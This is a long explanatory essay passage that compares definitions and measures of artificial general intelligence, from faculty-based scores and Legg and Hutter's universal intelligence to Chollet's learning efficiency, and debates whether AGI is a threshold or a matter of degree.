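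A system above the human median on all ten faculties would meet a standard that most people would not. If the faculties were unrelated in people, only about one person in a thousand (1 in 2¹⁰) would be above the median on all of them. The actual share is larger because people who are good at one kind of mental task tend to be good at others.

The choice of comparison group can greatly change a system's score. Suppose one adult in twenty can read a company's balance sheet, and a system reads balance sheets worse than four-fifths of those people. "Levels of AGI" compares the system with skilled adults, which puts it at the 20th percentile and so below Competent on this task. In a representative sample of adults, it would be at the 96th percentile, because only 4% would beat it. Burnell and colleagues score broad faculties rather than single skills, but comparison with a representative sample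 will still raise a system's score on any task that most people never learned.

Burnell and colleagues' paper profiles three hypothetical systems, because many of the necessary tests did not exist. To get some built, they announced a contest on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, with $200,000 in prizes. It covered the five faculties with the worst shortage of tests: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Entries closed on 16 April 2026, and the organizers promised results for 1 June. *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026), an account by an entrant in the executive functions track, says the motive was the difficulty of telling whether a model is solving a new problem or matching patterns from its training data. Entrants could try their tests on leading models, but that only ranks the models against one another. Placing them on the human scale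 would also require giving the tests to the representative sample of adults.

### What each framework leaves out

| | Morris and colleagues | Hendrycks and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor skill | Adds to generality but is not required | Excluded | Part of generation |
| Speed | No separate place | 10 of the 100 points | Outside the ten faculties, but worth measuring |
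| Creativity | Suggested for a future test | No separate score; tests of fluency cover part of it | Outside the ten faculties; executive functions cover part of it |
| Metacognition | Required | No separate score; the quiz for invented facts covers part of it | One of the ten faculties |
| Social ability | Suggested for a future test | Spread over several abilities | One of the ten faculties |

The office system that failed the coffee test could get a perfect AGI score from Hendrycks and colleagues, because they want to measure the mind and not the quality of its "actuators or sensors". It is less clear how Burnell and colleagues would rate it, because they list control of a body or robot under generation but don't say how much lacking a body should count against a system.

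Speed is hard to treat as a mental ability because it depends partly on equipment. Burnell and colleagues leave it out of the ten faculties for that reason, since a slow network can delay a good answer. The AGI score counts speed, so faster chips could bring a system closer to AGI without improving anything else about it. But leaving speed out altogether would also be a mistake, because a driverless car that recognizes a hazard too late has not coped with it.

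Burnell and colleagues leave creativity out because people disagree about how to define and measure it. A creative product should be both new and good, and judging what is good is subjective, especially when the product is entirely new. They would instead test some of the abilities that contribute to creativity, such as producing many distinct ideas. Goertzel's complaint that Astra lacks a creative spark would be hard to confirm or refute with any of the three frameworks.

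### Are human abilities the right parts of a machine?

Hendrycks and colleagues assume that a machine's intelligence should be divided into the same abilities that were found by studying differences between people, but there are good reasons to doubt this.

One objection is that a study of differences between people can miss what they have in common. Almost everyone has two legs, so a statistical study of why some people run faster than others would not find that legs matter. Factor analysis likewise cannot detect a mental ability that all the adults in a study have to the same degree, and a machine might lack that ability. CHC theory includes long-term memory storage, so using it exposed GPT-5's most obvious gap, but the model could have other gaps in abilities the theory leaves out. Burnell and colleagues are less open to this objection because they also drew on experiments, brain imaging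 and studies of patients. A patient who has lost an ability through injury can reveal an ability that everyone else has.

Another reason is that machines' scores may not cluster the way people's do. Krakauer treated 39 AI models released between 2019 and 2025 like people taking a battery of 14 benchmarks. Wherever there was enough data to compare two benchmarks, models that did better on one tended to do better on the other. For the 19 models with complete results on five benchmarks, a single factor accounted for 90% of the variation, compared with the 40 to 60% usual in people.

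The main factor's share fell over time. On four of the benchmarks, it was 92% for models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% for those released after September 2024, when companies began training models to reason at length before answering. Krakauer sees signs of a second factor, which separates problems that need a long search from those that mostly need recall. The later group of models had just four members, so this is only a hint. The benchmarks also covered mainly knowledge, mathematics and code, so they could not have revealed separate factors for hearing or long-term memory.

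Krakauer also explains why even the strong correlations are hard to interpret. Models are not a natural population like people, because developers build each model to improve on earlier ones, train models on overlapping data, and tune them to do well on known benchmarks. Later models therefore tend to be better at everything, which would produce a large common factor even if the underlying abilities were largely unrelated. Psychologists have a similar dispute over whether *g* in people is a real mental capacity or a convenient summary of scores.

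Hendrycks and colleagues accept part of this. They write that on-the-spot reasoning strongly predicts people's performance on other tests but may not do so for AI. They gave all ten abilities equal weight because they did not want to guess which matter most in a machine. This answers an objection to the weights, but the test still depends on those ten being the right abilities. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that psychologists developed CHC theory independently of any verdict about AI, but that adapting the tests and choosing the weights were later decisions. Evidence that the theory holds for people does not justify those decisions.

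Their better reply is that humans are the only existing example of general intelligence, so there is nowhere else to start. Burnell and colleagues say something similar but concede more. They think some aspects of human cognition are probably irrelevant to machines, and they expect machines to develop abilities that aren't on their list. They have already adjusted the list by adding the direct perception of text, which people can perceive only by sight, hearing or touch, and by dropping the division between short-term and long-term memory, because it describes how the brain works. They also admit that researchers have not yet shown how much each faculty matters for a machine's performance on practical tasks.

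These replies are enough if the purpose is to find out whether a machine can do what people can do. That test does not require the ten abilities to correspond to parts inside the machine. A system that cannot remember yesterday's conversation fails to match people, however its designers built it.

High scores are harder to interpret. When a person does well on Raven's matrices, a psychologist can infer that the person will probably do well on many other problems, because decades of data show that these abilities are correlated in people. No such data exist for a new AI system, which may have learned to solve that kind of puzzle and little else. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rewording questions and using similar but different ones to catch systems that have trained on the test. Morris and colleagues would go further and let testers keep adding tasks. They would consider a system general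 for practical purposes once testers can find only highly specialized or unusual failures.

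## What counts as AGI if the test is learning new things?

A system trained on thousands of Raven's matrices may learn to solve them and little else. To avoid that problem, several researchers define intelligence as the ability to learn and give little weight to the skills a system already has. The psychologist Herbert Woodrow called intelligence "the capacity to acquire capacity". The definition also affects how one judges people. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The adult can do far more, but the child may learn faster, so the answer depends on whether intelligence means what someone can already do or how fast they learn.

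### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who works on mathematical theories of AI, looked for what existing definitions of intelligence had in common. They settled on "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turned it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the next action.
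- μ is an environment, such as a game or a puzzle. It responds to each action with an observation and a reward.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. The formula covers only environments whose rewards can never add up to more than 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program has to run on a particular computer, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine.
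- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Σ means adding up the results for every environment that a computer could simulate, of which there are infinitely many.
- Υ (upsilon) is the total, the agent's universal intelligence.

Nobody tells the agent the rules or the goal, so it has to discover which actions bring reward. The total reward is capped, so the rewards in an endless game must eventually dwindle, and an agent that learns slowly will miss many of them.

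The weights favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. Legg and Hutter want agents to do well on average if they expect simple patterns. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects this use of Occam's razor. The weights are open to question, since the environments people care about may not be those that short programs can describe.

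An invented example applies the formula to two agents in three environments. In the first environment, Steady, one of two buttons always gives a reward. In the second, Alternating, a button gives a reward only if the agent pressed the other one last time. The third is chess. One agent is a simple learner that remembers which button it pressed last and learns which button tends to give a reward next, but it never wins at chess. The other is a perfect chess program that sends chess moves in every environment, so it gets no reward from the buttons.

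| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Learner's expected reward | Chess program's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Alternating | 4 bits | 1/16 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Chess | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 0 | 1 |

The learner scores (0.9 × 1/8) + (0.8 × 1/16) = 0.1625. The chess program scores 1/1,024, or about 0.001. A real program for the rules of chess would be much longer than 10 bits, so the true gap would be wider. Legg and Hutter likewise rank a learner that only keeps a table of which actions have worked above Deep Blue.

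AIXI, an imaginary agent that Hutter devised, gets the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment that fits what it has seen so far, gives the simpler ones more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Legg and Hutter don't say what score would count as AGI. They don't know how a human would score, and they suspect that some learning algorithms might do about as well as a human, because much of the human brain is specialized for handling information from human senses.

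### Problems with the universal score

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because there is no general way to find the shortest program that describes an environment. Doing so would require ruling out every shorter program, and there is no general way to tell whether a running program will ever stop. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition doesn't also have to be a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no pattern, although nobody can check a sequence for every possible pattern. A practical test could run an agent in a sample of environments and weight the results. Legg and Veness (2011) developed an approximation for this purpose in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

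The choice of reference machine is a more serious problem. Suppose a different machine had the rules of chess built in, so that describing chess took only 2 bits, while Steady took 8 and Alternating took 9. The chess program would then score 0.25 and the learner about 0.005, which reverses their ranking even though neither agent has changed.

Switching machines never changes an environment's complexity by more than a fixed number of bits, because each machine can run a translator for the other's programs. Legg and Hutter therefore expected switching between simple machines to make little difference to the scores of highly intelligent agents. But each bit doubles or halves an environment's weight, and Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that switching can change scores greatly. One machine they constructed can put 99% of the weight on an environment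 where AIXI's first action permanently ends all reward and any other first action permanently brings full reward. AIXI, the best possible agent on the original machine, then scores at most 0.01, while some other agents score at least 0.99. On another machine, an agent that does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective".

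They regarded the machines in these proofs as unnatural but knew of no satisfactory rule for deciding which machines are natural. Requiring a simple machine doesn't help much, because its simplicity has to be measured on another machine. Researchers could agree to use a particular machine. That would make the scores usable, but the choice of machine can change which of two systems scores higher, unlike the choice between metres and feet when comparing two people's heights.

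An agent could also score highly without learning. As Leike and Hutter point out, a program could get very close to AIXI's score by storing AIXI's early actions in a giant table, since later rewards hardly count. Legg and Hutter had already accepted such cases, writing that they "simply do not care" how a table succeeds if it does so in a huge range of environments. No such table could be built in practice, so a real agent could score well only by learning. But anyone who equates intelligence with learning needs a different definition.

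### Chollet's measure of learning efficiency

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. François Chollet, then at Google, objected to the habit of judging AI by its skill at particular tasks because, he argued, developers can produce that skill by programming in knowledge of a task or by supplying huge amounts of practice. An extreme example is a program that stores a vast number of situations from a video game, each with a good move, and handles a new situation by looking up the most similar one. With enough stored situations, it could master the game without getting better at anything else.

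OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2, came close to this. It beat top players after 45,000 years' worth of practice games. But within days of its release to the public, players who were not champions found strategies that reliably beat it. It could also play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100.

Chollet would compare the intelligence of two equally skilled systems by how much prior knowledge and practice each needed to reach that skill. Suppose systems A and B start with the same knowledge of cards, and each learns an unfamiliar card game until it wins 60% of its games against the same opponents. If A needed 200 hands of practice and B needed two million, Chollet would consider A more intelligent.

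For each task, Chollet's measure is roughly:

skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

Prior knowledge is the share of the solution's information the system held at the start. Experience is the relevant new information it received while practising, measured on the same scale. If a slow learner has to receive the same information again because it failed to absorb it, that information counts again, so experience can exceed 1. Generalization difficulty runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of the solution the starting system and the simplest program that would have performed perfectly during practice, taken together, still leave out.

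Suppose both systems in the card game have a skill of 1, a generalization difficulty of 0.5 and prior knowledge of 0.2 (all the numbers here are invented). If A's experience is 0.8 and B's is 3.8, A scores 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.5 and B scores 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 3.8) = 0.125, so A is four times as intelligent on this task. A third system, C, has developers who programmed the winning strategy into it. C plays as well as the others without any practice, but its generalization difficulty is close to zero because it already contained the solution, so its score is close to zero too.

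The full measure averages such scores over a chosen range of tasks, giving more weight to more valuable ones. Chollet chooses the tasks that humans can learn. On this view, an AGI would learn across that range about as efficiently as people do. The "big switch statement", a bundle of narrow programs, would fail because none of them could learn a task that its programmers hadn't foreseen.

Prior knowledge is hard to measure. Like Legg and Hutter's formula, Chollet's relies on the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can calculate it exactly. He recommends comparing only systems with similar prior knowledge, and says that AI systems with more of it than people are born with should not take a test built on this principle. Taken strictly, that would exclude any language model that has learned something relevant from the internet. The ARC puzzles, which Chollet designed to fit his definition,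 reduce the problem by relying only on knowledge that people seem to be born with, such as that objects persist and that small numbers can be added.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* warns that such puzzles may only measure aptitude for one kind of puzzle. This objection applies more to the test than to the definition, which covers every task in the chosen range. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, raises a more basic doubt. One speaker likes the definition but doubts that efficient learning accounts for everything people mean by intelligence. Chollet could largely agree, since he offers his definition as a useful guide for research, not as the "one true" definition.

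It is also unclear whether a system that has stopped learning counts as intelligent. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) measures learning efficiency by how much useful structure a system gains for the energy it spends. But it treats this as only one part of intelligence, because a trained system that is no longer learning would otherwise have none. Chollet accepts something close to that conclusion. For him, a trained network that can only play one game is a product of intelligence, and the intelligence lies in the process that made it. This sounds odd when applied to people, because a surgeon who could never learn another operation would still seem intelligent. But people become surgeons only by learning a great deal, so their skill is good evidence that they were able to learn. A machine's skill is weaker evidence, because its developers may have supplied that skill.

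### Adaptation with limited resources

Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources" in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019). *Artificial Open World for Evaluating AGI* (2022) explains that such a system has limited memory and processing time, must work in real time, and must handle tasks whose content its developers did not fix in advance. To adapt, it has to use its past experience to predict what will happen and decide how to divide its limited resources among more demands than it can meet.

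Legg and Hutter reject the reference to resources as "either superfluous, or wrong". If every real system has limited resources, the definition doesn't need to mention them. If someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be strange to say that machines built with it were not intelligent. They add that a rat with human abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller.

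Wang's definition concerns what a system does when it can't consider everything. Real systems always have to decide what to ignore, and Wang counts that as part of intelligence. The rat is a good objection to measuring intelligence by ability per gram of brain, but not to Wang's definition. AIXI has unlimited computing power and never has to ignore anything, so it can be the most intelligent agent possible by Legg and Hutter's definition and not intelligent at all by Wang's.

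However, a system could adapt sensibly and still achieve little. A published reply to Wang, *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, suggests giving success at tasks a slightly larger role, which would better match how people use the word "intelligence" for animals and human experts. It may also be impossible to give each system a score. *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2022) points out that one system can be more intelligent than another even if intelligence has no natural unit, and that some pairs may not be comparable.

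In *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025), Michael Timothy Bennett of the Australian National University builds on Wang's definition and sets the standard for AGI as an "artificial scientist", a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. It would have to choose what to investigate, plan and carry out useful experiments, learn what causes what, and balance gathering knowledge against using what it already knows. This standard excludes a system that answers scientific questions very well but can't decide which experiment to do next.

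Bennett also thinks that Legg, Hutter and Chollet all make the mistake of treating intelligence as a property of software alone. A program's success depends on the hardware that runs it and on the environment, which determines what counts as success. The best chess software will lose on a computer too slow to finish its moves in time. Bennett sees the reference machine problem as a case of the same mistake, because software affects the world only through the machine, and changing the machine can make almost any agent look best. He would assess software, body and environment together.

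Bennett counts one system as more adaptable than another if it can complete all the same tasks and more. This avoids having to choose how much weight each task gets, but it leaves many pairs of systems unranked. Suppose a machine could do everything a human scientist can except judge whether a sample smells wrong, and could also do at least one thing the scientist can't. Neither would rank above the other, however many extra tasks the machine could do.

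### Are humans general?

Chollet and Bennett both use humans as the standard for AGI, as do most definitions based on jobs or mental abilities. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) argues that a human standard cannot define generality because humans are not general. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, is a co-author.

They think people call human intelligence general because an ordinary educated adult can do many kinds of things, and because humans can specialize in seemingly anything, from plumbing to advanced mathematics. They consider both reasons circular, because people are judging the range of human abilities by a list of things that humans do. Evolution made people good at what mattered for survival, such as moving around and understanding what they see. People rarely notice the tasks outside their range,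 so they feel more general than they are.

Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but it isn't hard to write a program that plays far better. He is therefore good at chess only by human standards, and humans as a species are bad at it. Many animals also do things that humans can't do well, such as navigating by echoes.

Chollet had already given better evidence. People can find a nearly shortest route through a small set of points on a map, but they do worse than a very simple rule when asked for the longest route. They can fit flat shapes together easily and solid shapes less easily, but they effectively can't fit four-dimensional shapes together. Chollet compares intelligence to physical fitness. A fit person can do a wide range of things, such as running, swimming and climbing, but would soon die on Venus or in deep space.

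Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that a definition of AGI limited to human abilities isn't really general, and that one covering every computable task is unachievable. They base the second claim on the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which implies that no method beats any other when performance is averaged equally over every possible problem. They add that a system with finite energy would have almost none to spare for each of infinitely many tasks. Legg and Hutter had answered the theorem in 2007 by noting that it assumes all problems count equally, whereas their formula gives simple environments more weight. The same weighting weakens the point about energy, because an agent can score well by concentrating on the environments that count most.

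Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that the argument rests on a confusion between general and universal intelligence. In their view, a human brain could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have limited memory, time and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They are right about real brains, and we learn little about what people can do from an ability that would take a million years to exercise.

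A better reply is that "general" can mean "broad" rather than "unlimited". A hospital that treats a wide range of illnesses is called general even though it doesn't treat animals. Defining AGI as a machine with at least the range of human abilities isn't circular, because people can say what humans can do without first deciding whether humans are general. Chollet accepts that humans are highly specialized but still thinks a human standard is necessary, because human tasks are the only range that researchers can meaningfully assess. Burnell and colleagues add that a machine with all of people's cognitive abilities would be a historic milestone, and that would be true even if those abilities were a tiny share of all possible ones.

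The chess example is consistent with this reply because it concerns how well people play, not how many things they can learn. Carlsen loses to computers at chess, but he can drive, cook and hold a conversation, and he could learn a new game.

Goldfeder and colleagues expect the objection that they are arguing about a word. They answer that words matter when they name the goal of a field, and that a human standard could lead researchers to neglect useful things that people can't do. That risk is a good reason not to make AGI the only goal of AI research, but it doesn't show that the human standard is incoherent.

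Goldfeder and colleagues propose a different goal, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). An SAI could learn to outperform humans at anything humans can do, and to do useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure it by how fast it learns, which could reverse Chollet's ranking of the two card players. If B plays its two million hands in an hour and A takes a day to play its 200, B learns faster even though A learns more from each hand. They also leave open which tasks that humans can't do count as useful. To test whether a system could learn to beat people at everything people do, evaluators would still have to work out what people can do.

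## Is AGI a threshold or a matter of degree?

A system can do more or fewer jobs, match people in more or fewer mental abilities, and learn faster or slower, so AGI may not arrive at a particular moment. Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI had once imagined a "point in time that everyone agrees that is the AGI", but that it hasn't happened that way at all.

### Three meanings of "gradual"

People who call AGI gradual may mean that the concept has no sharp boundary, that capabilities improve smoothly, or that its effects on the world arrive gradually. Any one of these claims can be true while the other two are false, as hypothetical cases about office work show.

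| Only this is gradual | What happens |
|---|---|
| The concept | Nobody can say what share of office tasks a system must do to count as AGI. A new training method takes one system from 20% to 99% overnight, and firms hand over the work within a month. |
| Capability | The law defines AGI as a system that passes at least 800 of 1,000 fixed tests. One system passes 50 more each year. Insurers won't cover work by a system below the line, so firms wait until it reaches 800 and then all switch at once. |
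| Effects | The law is the same. A system jumps from 200 passes to 990 overnight, but firms take thirty years to reorganize around it. |

In chess, steady improvement by computers produced a sudden result. ArnoldIT's *AI, Horses, and Chess Masters* (2026) quotes Andy Jones's account, in which computers gained about 50 points a year on the Elo scale, which predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings. In 2000 a grandmaster could expect to win 90% of games against a computer, and ten years later to lose 90%. These figures don't quite fit together, since by the standard formula a swing that large takes about 760 points, or fifteen years at that rate. Still, the account is right that ratings can rise in a nearly straight line while the winner changes within a few years.

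### What a missing line proves

Philosophers call a word vague if it has borderline cases. In *Vagueness*, Varzi (2003) gives the example of "bald". Picasso was clearly bald, the Count of Monte Cristo clearly wasn't, and no exact number of hairs separates bald people from the rest.

*Vagueness* (Mahtani, 2018) uses a heap to illustrate the sorites paradox, which arises from careless reasoning about vague words. A million grains make a heap, and removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, so repeating the step seems to prove that a single grain is a heap. Philosophers disagree about what has gone wrong. Some think there is a sharp line that nobody can locate, while others think "this is a heap" becomes less true with each grain removed.

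A chess engine is clearly not AGI, and a machine that could learn and do everything any human can clearly would be, however the machines in between are classified. A narrow system could become general even if learning one more task is never enough to make it so. To conclude otherwise would also imply that nobody ever goes bald, since losing one more hair is never enough to make someone bald.

In June 2026 Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, compared progress toward AGI to a drive toward a region with uncertain borders. A driver heading for the Alps, for example, can't say exactly where they begin, but can tell that the mountains are getting closer and, later, that they are on every side.

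A threshold for AGI is harder to set than one for baldness because AGI depends on many quantities instead of mainly one. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related definitions. AI's progress has been jagged, leaving it far above human level at some things and far below it at others. If it had progressed evenly, from the level of a mouse to a chimp to a human, it might have met all the definitions at about the same time. Toner thinks the best systems now meet some people's definitions and fall well short of others'.

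A threshold for AGI may be useful even if it is arbitrary. In *Do we already have AGI?* (2026), Todd accepts that breadth and performance are both continuous but thinks the human level is a natural place to draw the line. Todd argues that an AI with a narrower range than people remains a tool that makes them more productive, while one that could do almost everything people do could act independently, more like an additional worker than a piece of equipment. This is a prediction about AI's effects, so it needs separate evidence.

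### Do capabilities improve smoothly?

Whether AGI is a threshold or a matter of degree depends partly on how one scores models' abilities. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), cite work by Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo on tests such as arithmetic with five-digit numbers. Small models get every problem wrong, but above a certain size, models suddenly get most of them right. If the test includes easier problems and gives credit for each correct digit, the jump disappears.

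If an answer has five digits and a model's chance of getting each one right is independent of the others, raising that chance from 50% to 80% to 95% raises the share of completely correct answers from 3% to 33% to 77%. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig conclude that general intelligence is continuous. But a bank can't use an account number with only four of its five digits correct, so the jump in completely correct answers is a real change for the bank.

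*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) offers broader evidence on whether AI improves in sudden leaps on narrow sets of tasks (crashing waves) or steadily across many tasks (rising tides). Experienced workers evaluated AI's performance more than 60,000 times, on over 6,000 tasks derived from a US government list of work tasks, and the results looked mostly like rising tides. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, success rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. However, the study included only text-based tasks that a language model could attempt, so its results can't show how smoothly AI would acquire an ability it lacks altogether.

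### "AGI is not a milestone"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who often criticize AI hype, think AI's effects will be gradual whatever happens to its capabilities. In a May 2025 essay for their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, they contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which was a real milestone because its explosion was unmistakable and it had immediate consequences. They expect neither to be true of AGI. Electricity, computing and the internet took decades to spread because firms had to develop products, train workers and change how they operated.

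They also distinguish capability, which is what a system can do, from power, which depends on what people let it do. They argue that society shouldn't and won't let AI run large medical experiments on people, so no AI will fully do a medical researcher's job, however capable it is. In their view, OpenAI's work-based definition of AGI therefore describes the state of the world and not just a machine, and people could confirm only in retrospect that a system had met it. They call a company's announcement that it has built AGI "not actionable" because it gives businesses and governments no reason to change their plans.

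The events of September 2026 fit this view fairly well. More than a year earlier, Jasmine Sun's *agi (disambiguation)*, published on jasmi.news, had predicted that a company would declare AGI, people would argue about it on Twitter, and the outside world would look "basically the same as the day before". Microsoft could once have lost valuable rights if OpenAI had declared AGI, but only because the two companies had agreed to those terms.

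The claim that effects must take decades is less secure. By Brockman's count, ChatGPT reached a billion users in under four years, though starting to use a chatbot is much easier than reorganizing a hospital around one. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that within two to ten years AI will begin improving itself in a loop, with results that overturn any argument about what AI can't do. Narayanan and Kapoor think that limits on computing and the slow pace of gathering real-world data would hold such a loop back. They admit they could be wrong and want systems that give early warning of one. They don't think a definition of AGI would provide that warning, because either AGI or the loop could exist without the other.

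In November 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and three members of the AI Futures Project published a joint statement in *Asterisk*, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. It defines "strong AGI" as systems that learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as the best humans. Both sides agree that if such systems came into use within a decade, the results would not be normal at all. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect this, because they think strong AGI would have to develop through slow contact with the real world. The AI Futures Project members also expect continuous progress, but much faster.

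This agreement narrows the claim that AGI is not a milestone. An announcement that a system meets some definition of AGI may change nothing, but good evidence that it could do everything on the list for strong AGI would give governments and businesses plenty to act on.

### The argument that AGI is already here

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig would replace a yes-or-no verdict on general intelligence with a "multidimensional scorecard", but they still think narrow and general systems differ in kind. A narrow system handles only tasks that its engineers envisioned, whereas a language model can take on a task that a user has just made up, such as finding pairs of opposites with the same number of letters. They compare the models of 2023 to ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was far slower and less reliable than later computers but already general-purpose, because it could follow loops and conditional instructions.

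The comparison with ENIAC is weaker than it looks. A machine with ENIAC's kind of generality can run any program given enough time and memory, but nobody has shown that a model able to attempt any task will do it well if it merely gets bigger or faster. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig note that a neural network can in theory approximate any function a computer can compute, but that doesn't mean training will produce the right network. Marcus (2023), in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, placed their essay in a long line of premature announcements. That history is a reason for caution, but it doesn't prove any particular announcement wrong.

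In the *Nature* comment *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) base their argument on how people judge one another. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they accept that any exact threshold is arbitrary but point out that people recognize clear cases, such as humans, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which don't.

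Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes three tiers of evidence used by Chen and colleagues. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second is expert performance, such as olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery. Chen and colleagues judge that language models have reached the first two. They would not require the third, because few humans reach it, or perfection or a humanlike way of thinking.

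A concept can have clear cases without a sharp boundary, but a language model might still be a borderline case. Todd listed things that the systems of early 2026 did worse than almost any human, including managing anything that took more than a couple of days and dealing with people trying to cheat them. Part of the list is out of date, since it included simple web navigation and Brockman named computer use as perhaps Astra's main advance.

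Philosophers raised other objections in the discussion at Daily Nous. Daniel Story noticed that Chen and colleagues begin by defining general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, yet call it anthropocentric to require tasks that involve a body. Tim Maudlin objected that a large enough look-up table could answer any typed question without being intelligent. He argued that when people infer intelligence from behaviour, they also know that the other person has a human brain and isn't secretly using a phone. This objection is serious if AGI means a certain way of producing answers, but it matters much less to someone who wants to know which jobs a machine could do.

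### A system with one missing faculty

Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness thinks current systems lack something essential. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system wouldn't need to read the whole internet, and would learn much better than people do after reading far less. Goertzel thinks current systems lack the creative spark.

Chen and colleagues answer complaints about how much data AI systems need by arguing that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level plays as well as one who took a single year. Chollet would still call the faster learner more intelligent. But the need for data is a matter of degree, and Bach's standard is well above the human one. Showing a difference in kind would require finding something that a system can't do without the missing faculty, however much its other abilities improve.

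Suppose an AI system manages office renovations that each take 50 working days. Every year it gets better at reading drawings, checking invoices and negotiating with builders, until it does any single day's work better than most managers. But its memory is poor, and each day it has a 50% chance of forgetting something vital, such as a promise to the electrician, which ruins the project. Its chance of finishing a renovation is 0.5 to the power of 50, which is effectively zero, and it will stay near zero until the system's memory improves, however much its other abilities do.

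| Chance of losing nothing vital on a given day | Chance of finishing the project |
|---|---|
| 50% | Effectively zero |
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 8% |
| 99% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 95% |

Memory could improve in arbitrarily small steps, and nobody could say exactly which step makes a system competent to manage a long project, such as a renovation. So the concept can stay vague and each ability can grow smoothly. But someone who tracked only abilities other than memory would see years of steady progress without one finished renovation, then a rapid change.

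The economic effects could be abrupt too. Both sides in Asterisk expect that, before strong AGI, automating one part of AI research will leave another part as the bottleneck, so research will speed up only moderately. In the renovation business, memory is the bottleneck, and the firm has to pay a person to remember things for the system. Once the system can remember for itself, the firm benefits from all the other improvements at once.

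All this assumes that nothing can substitute for the missing faculty. Brockman told Stratechery that two years earlier OpenAI would have said models needed to take in very long texts at once, but that shorter texts plus written notes had gone "unreasonably far". If notes raised the renovation system's daily success rate from 50% to 99%, it would finish most 50-day projects with the same poor memory, but it would still fail more than 99% of 500-day projects.

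### Proposals to abandon the term

In August 2025, Altman called AGI "not a super useful term" because companies and individuals define it in several ways (Newsio, 2025). He preferred to talk about continuing exponential growth in what models can do.

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) object to AGI mainly as a goal. They argue that the term hides disagreement about what researchers are trying to build, and that its vagueness makes for bad science, because a researcher who never says what "general" means can read many different results as support. Definitions can also present a choice of values as a technical matter, as OpenAI's does by putting economic value first. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want the field to pursue many specific goals, and to give other disciplines and the people AI affects more say in choosing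 them.

They concede that a better definition, such as DeepMind's grid of levels, might avoid some of these problems. They still reject AGI as a goal, partly because people usually want it to be a single unifying vision, which conflicts with having many goals, and partly because the words "intelligence" and "general" encourage hype however carefully anyone defines them. If the field insists on one overall aim, they suggest benefiting human beings, which is even vaguer than AGI. Their argument is about what researchers should aim for, and it doesn't show that a machine with human range is impossible or unimportant. People outside AI companies also still need a way to discuss what those companies are trying to build.

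Toner thinks the term "AGI" was useful when every AI system was narrow and far from meeting any definition of it, but that people who expect AI to transform the world should now name the development they think will do it, such as AI that fully automates AI research, or AI that no longer needs humans to supply its energy and chips. Another of Toner's suggestions, AI as adaptable as humans, is less of an improvement because it brings back the questions of which humans and which tasks. Todd also recommends naming specific developments and offers a test for automated AI research: whether progress would slow more if a company stopped using the AI than if it fired all its human researchers. That test has borderline cases too, but a company could partly answer it by switching the AI off for a month.

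## Can the distance to AGI be stated as a percentage?

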